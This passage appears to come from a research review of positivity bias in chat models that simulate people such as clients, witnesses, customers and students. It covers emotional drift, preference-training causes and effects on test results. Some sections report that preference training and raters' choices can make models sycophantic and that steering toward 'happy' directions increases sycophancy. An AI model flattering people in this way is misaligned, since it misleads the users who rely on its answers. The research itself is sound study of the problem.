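| Variability of valence | 0.131 | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.129 |
| Mean arousal | −0.101 | −0.026 | −0.080 | −0.024 |
| Variability of arousal | 0.111 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.100 |

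On average, the synthetic counsellors were more positive than the real ones, but the synthetic clients were not. Synthetic sessions therefore scored as more positive overall (0.276 against 0.233), and anyone who didn't separate the speakers might wrongly attribute the difference to the clients.

Arousal varied about 9% less for clients and 13% less for counsellors in the synthetic sessions than in the real ones. The clients' difference was statistically significant in six of the ten comparisons. Clients' valence was probably about equally variable in both kinds of session. Wang and colleagues say in their discussion that real sessions varied more in both arousal and valence, but their table shows synthetic clients varying more in valence than real ones. This difference was significant in only one of the ten comparisons.

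The text is also inconsistent about average valence. It describes real and synthetic clients as similar, then reports a significant difference in nine of ten comparisons. The second statement is probably a mistake, since the averages are 0.2344 and 0.2339. It may have been intended to describe dominance, the feeling of being in control, on which the clients' averages did differ.

In all ten comparisons, synthetic clients returned to their usual valence faster than real clients did after moving away from it. They returned about 20% faster from lows and 24% faster from highs, so their good moods faded faster too. Their spells of unusually positive language were slightly longer than those of real clients (4.6 emotion words against 4.1) and their negative spells were slightly shorter (4.1 against 4.3), which is at most a weak sign of positivity.

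None of these measures compares the end of a session with its beginning, so they cannot show whether clients drifted. Wang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence by correlating the emotional arcs of pairs of clients, which measures how closely their valence rose and fell together. The correlation averaged 0.215 between two synthetic clients and 0.015 between two real ones. Wang and colleagues take the first figure as a sign of limited consistency among synthetic clients. But the much lower figure for real clients suggests that synthetic clients share an emotional course that real clients lack, much like the uniform route of the depressed patients. The correlation does not show whether that course goes up or down.

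Some clients in the real sessions may have been acting, since the researchers' search terms included "CBT role play". An actor's emotions may follow a tidier course than a patient's, which would make synthetic clients look more lifelike than they are.

### Witnesses under questioning

Drifting towards positive emotion is only one way a simulated conversation can go wrong as it unfolds. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, built simulated witnesses to let lawyers practise depositions, where they question a witness under oath before trial. They based the witnesses on 300 transcripts from US lawsuits against opioid manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies.

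One study tracked emotion over a long deposition by measuring how strongly the testimony matched directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. Emotion in the real and simulated testimony rose and fell together only slightly. The average correlation was 0.148, equivalent to about 2% of shared variation, though this was higher than in any of 1,000 versions with the timing shuffled. Emotion in the simulated testimony also changed more smoothly and covered a smaller range.

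Vetticaden and colleagues call this measure exploratory and have not checked it against people's judgements of the witnesses' demeanour. They do not report that the witnesses became more positive. The simulator's design may have contributed to the smoothness. It scores each witness on six qualities, such as composure and agreeableness, and after each question it adjusts the scores slightly and pulls them back towards that witness's baseline. This makes both sudden outbursts and a gradual slide into friendliness less likely. In a separate test, combative witnesses nearly always gave usable answers eventually, but 97.3% of those answers still contained signs of hostility.

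### Models that drift without playing anyone

When two chat models talk with no person to imitate, any pattern their conversations share comes from the models and the set-up. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of chat models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. One model argued for and the other against, but neither played a particular person. They use "attractor state" to mean a way of behaving that conversations settle into regardless of topic.

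Another language model graded the messages. Between the first three turns and the last three, the average positivity score rose from 0.156 to 0.479 and negativity fell from 0.311 to 0.128. Agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688 on a scale from −1 to +1. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Positivity, start | Positivity, end | Negativity, start | Negativity, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
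| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, became less negative by turning more neutral rather than more positive, so a study that counted only positive messages would find no drift in it. Valence, measured roughly as positivity minus negativity, rose in all six models, by less than 0.1 in Nemotron and more than 0.5 in Qwen 3.5.

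Models' positivity also depended on which model they debated. They scored 0.21 lower when they debated Grok 4.1 than when they debated a copy of themselves, and 0.13 higher when they debated GPT-4o mini. The partner may also affect simulated patients and customers, who often talk to another chat model. A study that pairs a simulated patient with one kind of simulated therapist measures the drift for that pair only, and a blunter therapist might produce less drift.

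Some of the late positivity probably comes from having to keep talking. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ran out of points to disagree on and spent the later turns thanking and praising each other, whereas two people would have stopped once they agreed. The study had no human debaters for comparison, so it shows a rise in valence but not how much of that rise is positive drift. A simulated chat with a fixed number of turns carries the same risk, because the speakers have to fill any turns left after they run out of things to say.

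Anthropic reported an extreme case in its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. When two copies of the model talked freely, they tended to begin with philosophy, move on to thanking each other and end in symbolic messages with very few words. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. According to Ko and Geiping, it appeared in more than 90% of the conversations. They found a milder version in their own debates, where Claude Opus 4.5 debated New Year's resolutions with a copy of itself and ended with lines such as "A moment of quiet appreciation" and "Stillness shared".

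These conversations are poor evidence about simulated people, because each Claude was speaking as itself, with no personality to maintain, no reason to be upset, and no task that could go badly. They do show how far a chat model's own tendencies can move a conversation when nothing in the situation counteracts them.

Giving a model a character does not necessarily stop it from drifting towards positive emotion. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes 100-turn conversations in which three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, were instructed to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic models became less adversarial, and the cold ones used more empathic and human-like language. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed closest to its sarcastic persona, and the fall in its negative emotion was not quite significant (p = 0.056). These personas are closer to a simulated customer than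 two unprompted Claudes are, but they prescribe only a manner of speaking, not circumstances such as missing money that would give a customer a reason to stay cold.

### A crowd that can panic

Models do not move towards positive emotion in every situation. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) placed agents with different personalities in a virtual crowd and used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to generate their emotions. Every few seconds, the model received a description of what an agent could see and hear, then updated the agent's valence and arousal and selected an expression, such as a smile or a scream. The program contained no rule for passing emotion from one agent to another.

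Valence moved in the direction the scene suggested. During an evacuation with one panicked agent, the crowd's average valence fell from −0.12 to −0.35. At a concert with one elated agent, it rose from 0.11 to 0.52. In a calm plaza where nothing happened, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. That small rise could be mild positive drift or how people feel when they stroll through a pleasant plaza.

Panic also spread between agents. In a line of 26 agents with four panicked ones at one end, the others spent 60% of their time in a state of negative valence and high arousal. When Durupinar hid every agent's expressions from the others, the figure dropped to 9%, so the agents were reacting to one another and not only to their surroundings.

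Reaching safety did not restore every agent's mood either. In a longer version of the evacuation, the agents gathered outside and waited. The share of agents who were alarmed peaked at 47% within the first 20 seconds, then settled at an average of 22%. Some runs ended with no alarmed agents, and one ended with 76%. If the model always pulled its characters towards cheerfulness, they should all have calmed down.

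Durupinar had no human crowd to compare the agents with, and does not claim that real crowds behave this way. If real evacuees recover faster than these agents did, the simulation has a negative bias. The results also changed when other models made the agents' decisions. The agents never held a conversation either. They picked expressions from a fixed list and reported their valence as a number, so they had little opportunity to exchange the thanks and encouragement that made the debating models more positive.

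## Why chat models lean positive

The extra positivity could come from a model's training text, the ratings that shape its answers, the helpful character it plays by default, the persona it is given or the messages it answers. Several of these causes can act at once. Most of the evidence comes from studying other things, such as an assistant's own answers, so it applies only indirectly to simulated people.

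### How ratings could make a model more positive

Researchers often suspect preference training. Developers commonly begin it by building a reward model, which gives each answer a score *R*. They fit the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer a rater would choose:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*ᴀ − *R*ʙ))

Suppose two answers are equally useful, but one is warmer and raters choose it 55% of the time. The formula turns this into a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Developers then train the chat model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The best trade-off between the two changes the odds of the warmer answer as follows:

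new odds = old odds × e^(score gap/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first and β is 0.1, the new odds are 7.4 to 1, so the warmer answer now appears 88% of the time. Real training may stop short of this, but a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, aims at the same trade-off without a separate reward model.

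Preference training produces positive text when the ratings favour it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) includes a test with positive sentiment as the goal. Even with deliberately flawed ratings, text from a model trained with DPO beat the starting model's text in 83% of comparisons.

Ordinary ratings may favour positive text too. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* found that preferred answers were more positive than rejected ones in both PRISM and UltraFeedback, two widely used collections of rated answers (p < 0.001). The gap was larger in PRISM. But with about 650,000 answers in total, even a tiny gap would be statistically significant.

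The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and the raters may not have been responding to valence at all. PRISM supplied 97,108 preferred answers and only 39,634 rejected ones, so the two groups were not matched one to one. If questions about holidays get more cheerful answers and higher ratings than questions about debt, preferred answers could be more positive overall even if nobody favoured the more cheerful of two answers to the same question.

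Other qualities could also produce the gap. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often favour long answers and can favour exclamation marks. Length and exclamation marks also lead to more extreme scores from VADER, the word-list tool used for the simulated chats. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people were somewhat more likely to rank sycophantic answers first (odds ratio 1.18), and the effect was larger for specific answers (1.33). Agreement is often pleasant to read, so raters who reward it may accidentally reward positive text.

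Researchers could test for causation by training two copies of one base model, one on the original ratings and the other on pairs of answers with equal valence, and then having both simulate the same people. If the two copies were equally positive, a preference for positive answers could not be the cause.

### Do reward models favour positive words?

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined the rating step by asking ten open reward models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer, roughly 128,000 to 256,000 words, word fragments and symbols. Positive words scored higher than negative ones. In eight of the ten, scores also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones.

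However, a good answer to that question has to be positive. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, so these reward models seem to score how well a word fits the question rather than how pleasant it is. A reward model might likewise give an angry line a high score if the prompt clearly called for an angry customer. In that case, the bias could arise because training seldom includes such prompts.

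Christian and colleagues suspect that the usual practice of asking raters to choose the better of two answers, rather than the worse, makes reward models more sensitive to differences among positive words. But some noncommittal answers, such as "depends", scored well whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst thing, and rewarding those answers would make a model more neutral.

Findings about single words may not apply to conversation. A benchmark used in *BiasReducer* (2026) lists sentiment, along with length and sycophancy, among seven superficial qualities that can influence automatic ratings of full answers. This does not show whether positive sentiment usually raises or lowers ratings.

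Reward models also start out as language models, so some of their preferences may come from pre-training. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model ranked words more similarly than those built on different ones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that, on the same "greatest thing" question, a Llama chat model leaned towards "freedom" and three Gemma chat models leaned towards "love". A positive lean in the ratings could therefore have come from the pre-training text.

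### Comparing models before and after post-training

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not express more positive emotion than its base model. The result was nearly the opposite, which counts against the idea that post-training makes models more positive in general. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and averaged its internal activity over the stories for each one. They then subtracted the average for all emotions, which left a direction in the activity that corresponded to each emotion. Adding the "happy" or "loving" direction made the model more sycophantic, so these directions affect what it writes.

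The researchers then measured the activity just before the Assistant's reply in the base and post-trained versions. Post-training had strengthened directions such as "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective", and weakened "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". Overall, valence and arousal both fell. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (r = 0.90). When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version said it was flattered, while the post-trained version said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

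This result is evidence against the idea that post-training raises valence everywhere. But it concerns the Assistant rather than a character, and a model that has become more sober as itself could still play customers who are too mild. Other models may also change differently. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) made a similar comparison in three sizes of Google's Gemma. The changes in the largest model correlated only weakly with those in the two smaller ones (0.23 and 0.17), and Gemma's changes had little or no relation to Claude's.

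There is also some doubt about what the directions represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that averages of word vectors, which ignore context, can reproduce much of the evidence that such directions capture emotion concepts. A rise along the "gloomy" direction may therefore partly reflect words that tend to appear in gloomy passages.

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, report a third pattern, the flattening described earlier. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and measured how widely sentiment varied across the summaries. Preference training with a reward model reduced the variance by 30 to 40%, and DPO reduced it by 25 to 30%.

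The researchers attribute the flattening to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but a stronger penalty should keep the summaries closer to that model, whose variance was 0.210. Instead, variance fell from 0.184 with the weakest penalty to 0.073 with the strongest. Until someone explains or replicates this result, the study is weak evidence about the cause of flattening.

### A lean in the training text

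Some positivity may be present before any post-training. Marks and Vollberg found that most chat models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, and so did a base model, Llama 3.1 405B. On their scale from −50 to +50, the base model's average fitted rating was +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing £5. They suggest the model may have inherited this pattern from human language, in which positive words are more frequent, even though bad events usually affect people more than good ones.

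They call the base-model result preliminary. The provider withdrew the model before the main experiment, so the data come from an earlier version with slightly different prompts. Those prompts also labelled the speakers "user" and "assistant", and base models learn from web text that can include chatbot transcripts, so this one may have been imitating a chat model. However, the chat version of the smaller Llama 3.1 70B was the only chat model that didn't clearly lean towards gains. The models differ in size and the prompts differ in wording, but the comparison provides no evidence that post-training added to the asymmetry.

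The asymmetry also largely disappeared when two of the chat models rated all the sums together. In a second task, about share prices, it disappeared even when they rated outcomes one at a time with their earlier ratings in context. A model simulating a conversation also has earlier messages in context, so a lean in isolated ratings may not carry over to conversations.

Positivity bias means writing more positively than the simulated people would, so positive training text causes it only if the text is also more positive than theirs. This is plausible for customer service, because companies seldom publish their angriest conversations.

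The chatroom study documents a mismatch of this kind for occupations. Professionals account for 52.2% of occupation mentions in a large collection of books, but only 10.4% of the world's workers. Between 26.6% and 62.2% of the roles that the models invented for the chats were professionals. None of these studies includes a similar count for emotions. If a base model expressed the same valence as real customers in comparable situations, training text would not explain the bias there.

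### When the Assistant takes over the role

A model may have learned how angry customers write and still answer as the Assistant. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this in Qwen 3.5 9B, an open chat model. They collected 720 conversations between people and chatbots, spread evenly over 24 types of conversation. The model reflected on each conversation twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. The researchers recorded its internal activity, *h*, at the start of each reflection and averaged the differences:

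**v** = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(conversation, user) − *h*(conversation, assistant)]

Here *N* is the number of conversations. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its subject largely cancels out, leaving the difference between the two roles in **v**, the "user role vector". This vector pointed modestly away from most of the 20 assistant traits tested, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative".

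They then steered the model by adding **v** to its activity as it wrote, at up to 0.3 times the size of that activity. Its requests became shorter and more casual. At one of the most responsive layers, the requests' score for resembling real users' messages rose from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05.

Steering also made the model more likely to predict that a user would give up on a chatbot. The share of conversations in which it predicted an exit rose from 48% to 67%, but it predicted the exact turn correctly in at most 5.9% of them. With the strongest steering, about 15% of the simulated users left after the first turn.

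In a maths tutoring test, the model played a struggling student. The table shows how many of the students' messages contained each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Real students | Simulated, no steering | Simulated, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

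With the strongest steering, the simulated students' rates exceeded those of real students by an average of 17.9 percentage points. Steering caused only part of this overshoot. By the same calculation, the unsteered students were already about 7 points too high because they asked far too many questions. Steering exaggerated doubt and mistakes but brought misunderstanding close to the real rate.

Overall similarity to real students rose only from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5, and the gain came entirely from writing style. Steering can also make simulated people less individual. When the prompt described a particular student, the most strongly steered conversations were most often the ones that expressed that student's traits least.

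These experiments show that the default role affects how a simulated user behaves. Jeong and colleagues did not measure valence, so the experiments do not show whether the role also causes positivity bias. A simulated student can doubt an answer and still sound cheerful. If steering made complaints shorter but no less pleasant, the assistant role would explain wordiness and over-engagement but not the excess positivity.

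The study also suggests a possible cause of positive drift. In 100 longer conversations, the simulated user's activity along **v** declined over the turns. The assistant's side followed recorded conversations, so the decline did not depend on a partner adapting to the simulated user. This decline would cause positive drift if valence rises as the user role fades, but the study did not test whether it does.

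The Assistant can also influence words the model writes for someone else. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* repeats the coin-flip test on open models, with the model predicting how the user's coin lands. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B assigned about 83% probability to the side that led to the harmless task, while base models mostly stayed close to 50%. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, which has a released copy from each stage of training, the bias first appeared clearly at the DPO stage.

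After Llama 3.1 8B was trained further on bad advice about extreme sports or finance, the user it predicted came to favour harmful tasks, as the Assistant did, even though the users' messages in that training were ordinary. This is the closest evidence that preference training can alter a character other than the Assistant. However, it concerns a preference for harmless tasks, and a user can still be furious in a harmless message.

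### Training against hostile and despairing speech

Developers have good reasons to train an assistant not to insult users or fall into despair, but the same training could soften a character who should do either. One reward model that Christian and colleagues tested gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs, profanity and words for violence, which they interpret as a trace of training for harmlessness. Another reward model from the same developer gave its lowest scores mostly to code fragments, so this influence varies.

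In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) provide causal evidence that a little training can suppress negative expression. They gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles, rejected every answer and had another model score the frustration in the replies from 0 to 10. After eight turns, over 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it was "breaking down".

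The researchers then paired 280 frustrated replies with calm replies to the same puzzles and trained Gemma on the pairs with DPO. Across their tests, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. The effect extended to other kinds of question and to conversations longer than those in the training data. Gemma also showed less negative emotion in an open-ended test designed to provoke anger, fear and depression.

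Gemma spoke as itself throughout the experiment, so the results do not show that it would play a calmer widower or customer after the training. Researchers could test this by having both versions play the same distressed people. Chat models can write recognisably negative text on request, so such training would more likely change what a character expresses by default than remove the model's ability to express anger.

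Post-training can increase expressed distress as well as suppress it. Soligo and colleagues had base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue the same partly written replies. The base models expressed broadly similar amounts of frustration. Post-training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. When the opening was still neutral, Gemma's chat version expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo. The direction of the effect therefore depends on how a developer trains its model, so a result from one family may not hold for another.

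### Personas that models write

If a model also writes the persona, a simulation can lean positive before the simulated person says anything. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models. The simplest personas contained only facts drawn from census data, such as age, sex, race and state. For the second kind, a model added details such as income and occupation from fixed lists. For the third, it also added open-ended details such as politics and leisure, and for the most detailed kind, it wrote a free description of the person.

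The more the model wrote, the more positive the persona scored on TextBlob, a sentiment analysis tool. The free-form descriptions often contained words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. When a prompt describes a customer as proud, settled and close to family, it gives the model little basis for portraying rage.

The measured rise in positivity may exaggerate the problem. A bare list of age, sex, race and state contains almost nothing for a sentiment tool to score, so nearly any description with a few pleasant words would seem more positive. Li and colleagues also had no self-descriptions from real people, who tend to describe themselves favourably too. Comparing a model's descriptions of particular people with their self-descriptions would show how much of the positivity is excessive.

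The added detail changes how the simulated people behave. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and answered for them, the most detailed personas voted Democratic in every state in a simulated 2024 US election. This political shift may have little to do with emotion. Model-written personas also can't be the only source of positivity bias, because OmniBehavior's models received real users' profiles and histories and still wrote customers who sounded milder than the real ones.

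### Feedback between agents

In a simulated group, each agent answers text that another agent has written, so a small lean can build up. Suppose each message keeps a fraction *r* of the previous message's valence and adds a constant lean *a*:

next valence = *a* + *r* × previous valence

Over a long conversation, valence settles at *a*/(1 − *r*), where *a* is the agents' positive lean and *r* is the share of the previous message's valence that each reply keeps. With a lean of 0.1, the first reply to a neutral message has a valence of 0.1. The conversation settles at 0.2 if agents keep half of the previous valence and at 0.5 if they keep 80%. Without a lean, valence returns to neutral however closely the agents copy one another, so feedback can only enlarge an existing lean. People also respond to one another's emotions, so feedback adds to the bias only if the agents have a larger lean than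 people or copy one another more strongly than people do.

The chatroom study found signs of stronger copying. Consecutive messages were closer in meaning in the simulated chats than in the human ones, and messages grew more alike over the first 30 turns. Words from the first few messages also stayed important for longer. In one chat, after an agent mentioned a park, the others kept talking about picnics and relaxing there. This shows that the agents repeated content, though not necessarily mood. The rise in valence with group size also fits the feedback explanation, but the larger groups had longer chats too.

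Replacing the other agents' messages with recorded human ones would separate the model's own bias from the effect of feedback between agents. If valence rose just as much, feedback would not be responsible. The bias can arise without feedback, since OmniBehavior's simulated customers showed it when models wrote only one message at a time after a real history.

### What reasoning models suggest

In the simulated chatrooms, o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model were less positive than the models that answer directly. The chatroom study suggests that reasoning before answering may counteract a model's tendency to please the other speaker. For example, a model playing an angry customer might write an angrier message if it first works out why the customer is angry. The two reasoning models also repeated earlier content less, so their difference from the other models isn't limited to emotion.

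*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* tests two versions of OLMo, Instruct for ordinary chat and Think for reasoning, through the same stages of training. Instruct acquired the coin-flip bias, while Think stayed near the base model throughout. The difference may come from their preference training. Instruct's preference data compared chat answers, while Think's compared a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's and so gave little reward for an assistant's manner.

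A reasoning model could therefore be less positive because its training put less weight on pleasant conduct, whether or not it reasons before a reply. But the coin-flip result concerns harmlessness, and o3's training may not resemble OLMo's. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would hold the training constant. If its simulated people were equally positive both ways, the preference data would be the better explanation.

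## What the bias does to the results of a simulation

A company that tests two service systems on simulated customers mainly wants to know which system is better. Simulated customers who are too cheerful do no harm to that comparison if they are equally too cheerful with both systems. Let *h* be the average valence of real customers and *b* the positivity bias. The simulated difference between systems A and B is

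(*h*ᴀ + *b*ᴀ) − (*h*ʙ + *b*ʙ) = (*h*ᴀ − *h*ʙ) + (*b*ᴀ − *b*ʙ).

When the bias is the same for both systems, the last term is zero and the comparison comes out right.

### Ceilings, missing reactions and feedback

The upper limit of a rating scale can make the bias smaller for one system than for another. Suppose people rate system A at 3 and system B at 4 on a five-point scale, and simulated customers give ratings 1.5 points higher where the scale allows. They rate A at 4.5 and B at 5, so the difference between the systems shrinks from one point to half a point.

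A missing reaction does more damage. Suppose real customers get angry in 30% of conversations with A and 10% with B, while simulated customers get angry in 3% and 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates *p* and *q*, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a tester needs roughly this many conversations per system:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

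To detect a difference in how often systems A and B make customers angry, a tester needs about 60 conversations per system with people, or about 3,800 with simulated customers. Simulation saves money here only if a simulated conversation costs less than about a sixtieth of a human one. Even then, the tester would report a difference of one percentage point when the real one is 20. A tester who stopped at 60 simulated conversations per system would expect about two angry customers with A and one with B.

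Feedback between messages can even make a simulation show the opposite of the real effect. In the earlier model of a conversation, each message keeps a fraction of the previous message's valence and adds a constant lean. Suppose a forum tests a redesign that raises the fraction users keep from 50% to 80%. Real users annoyed by the topic have a lean of −0.1, and their threads settle at −0.2 without the redesign and −0.5 with it. Simulated users have a lean of +0.1, and their threads settle at +0.2 without the redesign and +0.5 with it. The redesign makes real users angrier and simulated users happier, even though the simulated lean is too high by the same 0.2 in both versions.

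In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) ran a real comparison much like the one between systems A and B. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes with an AI agent that was either helpful or deliberately confusing. People reported more frustration with the confusing agent than with the helpful one (0.16 versus 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 versus 0.38). A simulator given only a prompt adapted less realistically to an unfamiliar agent than simulators that drew on human conversations, even though its prompt included an instruction to quit if it felt too annoyed.

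### Customers who make the task easier

Zhou and colleagues measured how much simulated customers can inflate a test score. A customer service agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of its tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. At that upper end, its failure rate was 22.2% instead of 36.4%, a reduction of about four in ten failures. Most general-purpose models raised the score. Four models built to imitate people lowered it, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

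One example shows how a simulator can make a task easier. In an exchange that took eight turns, a person returning an air purifier gave a name and postcode, then a user ID, and later was not sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, volunteered the relevant details and finished in three turns.

Zhou and colleagues also write that the simulators lacked realistic frustration, but their counts give this less support. On a set of 50 tasks, words expressing emotion or frustration appeared in 1.3% of people's turns and 1.3% of GPT-5-mini's. The word list would miss a customer who repeats "Wrong reservation", and the human participants were playing a role, so they had little to be frustrated about. Still, these figures give no reason to attribute the inflated scores to missing frustration. The participants also dealt with only one agent, so the study cannot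 show whether simulators would rank two agents incorrectly.

*Lost in Simulation* gives evidence that the error varies from task to task. The researchers sorted 18 shopping tasks into six levels by how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five attempts with a customer simulated by GPT-4o. Participants in the United States then tried the tasks with the same agent. Overall, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people and 50% with simulated customers, but these rates were close only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately easy tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with people.

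Some of this pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed by chance. But the choice of simulator also matters. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, changing the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

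Simulating a single population also hides differences between real ones. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Politeness probably doesn't explain the gap, because the two groups used polite words in similar shares of turns (19.1% and 19.7%). The simulated customers used far more polite words than any human group.

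The researchers then told the simulated customers to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation. Averaged over the six levels, the mismatch with people fell by 4.9 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians.

These changes may be partly noise. Overall success fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, or three fewer successes in 90 attempts. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, but a task with an even chance of success would change level about three times in four if the researchers repeated the same five attempts. The test also provides little evidence about positivity bias, because a customer who stops saying "please" may be no angrier.

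### Customers who decide not to buy

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Unlike people who play customers, these parents had to decide whether to spend their own money. In 793 of the conversations, the parent paid.

Chen took 374 of these conversations, stopped each at up to three points and had Claude write the parent's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.40 higher than the real ones for parents who never paid, and 0.09 higher for those who did.

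| Stage of the message | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Real non-buyers resisted 9 percentage points more often than real buyers, but this difference disappeared in the simulation. Chen describes the simulated buyers as almost exact, which is true of their average position on the scale, but they too were considering a purchase much more often than real buyers were.

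Positivity bias can make sales tactics look better than they are. Right after a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents and 75.2% of simulated ones were considering a purchase, compared with 3.5% and 4.7% after a neutral question. The gap was about 42 points for real parents and 70 for simulated ones. The agent chose when to pitch, so neither gap is the true effect of pitching. But a company that trained a sales agent on the simulated parents would teach it to pitch too much.

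Chen also tried a prompt that allowed the simulator to be uninterested, curt or impatient. The overall error fell from +0.24 steps to −0.04, but the gap between non-buyers and buyers barely changed (0.29 instead of 0.30), because simulated buyers now seemed too reluctant. Chen concludes that the simulator cannot identify who should lose interest and that prompting cannot fix this.

However, even a perfect model of customers in general would show some gap of this kind. A parent who is about to decline may know it, but the simulator has only a profile and the conversation so far. At best, it can write what such parents typically write next, which will be too keen for those who later decline and too reluctant for those who later pay. The instructed version may therefore be good enough to simulate a whole population of parents. But missing information does not explain the standard version's overall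 bias.

Chen's scale measures willingness to buy, which can change independently of valence. In one case, the real parent ended the exchange with "Thanks teacher", while the simulated parent complained about the price and asked for a discount, a less pleasant reply that shows more willingness to buy.

### Users who push back for the wrong reasons

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* tests whether a simulator reacts to a change in the assistant's behaviour, using 1,777 real conversations in which an assistant challenged or endorsed a user's belief. The table shows how often the next message contained pushback. The Claude models wrote replies for only about 200 conversations, so their figures are rougher.

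| Who wrote the user's message | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| People, smaller sample | about 21% | 9.4% | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |

Sonnet pushed back more than twice as often as people did, but it came much closer than Luna to the human difference between the two situations. Its error was roughly constant, so it largely cancels when the situations are compared. Luna's overall rate was nearer to the human one, but a researcher using Luna would conclude that users do not care whether an assistant disagrees with them. The accuracy of a simulator's average is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its comparisons.

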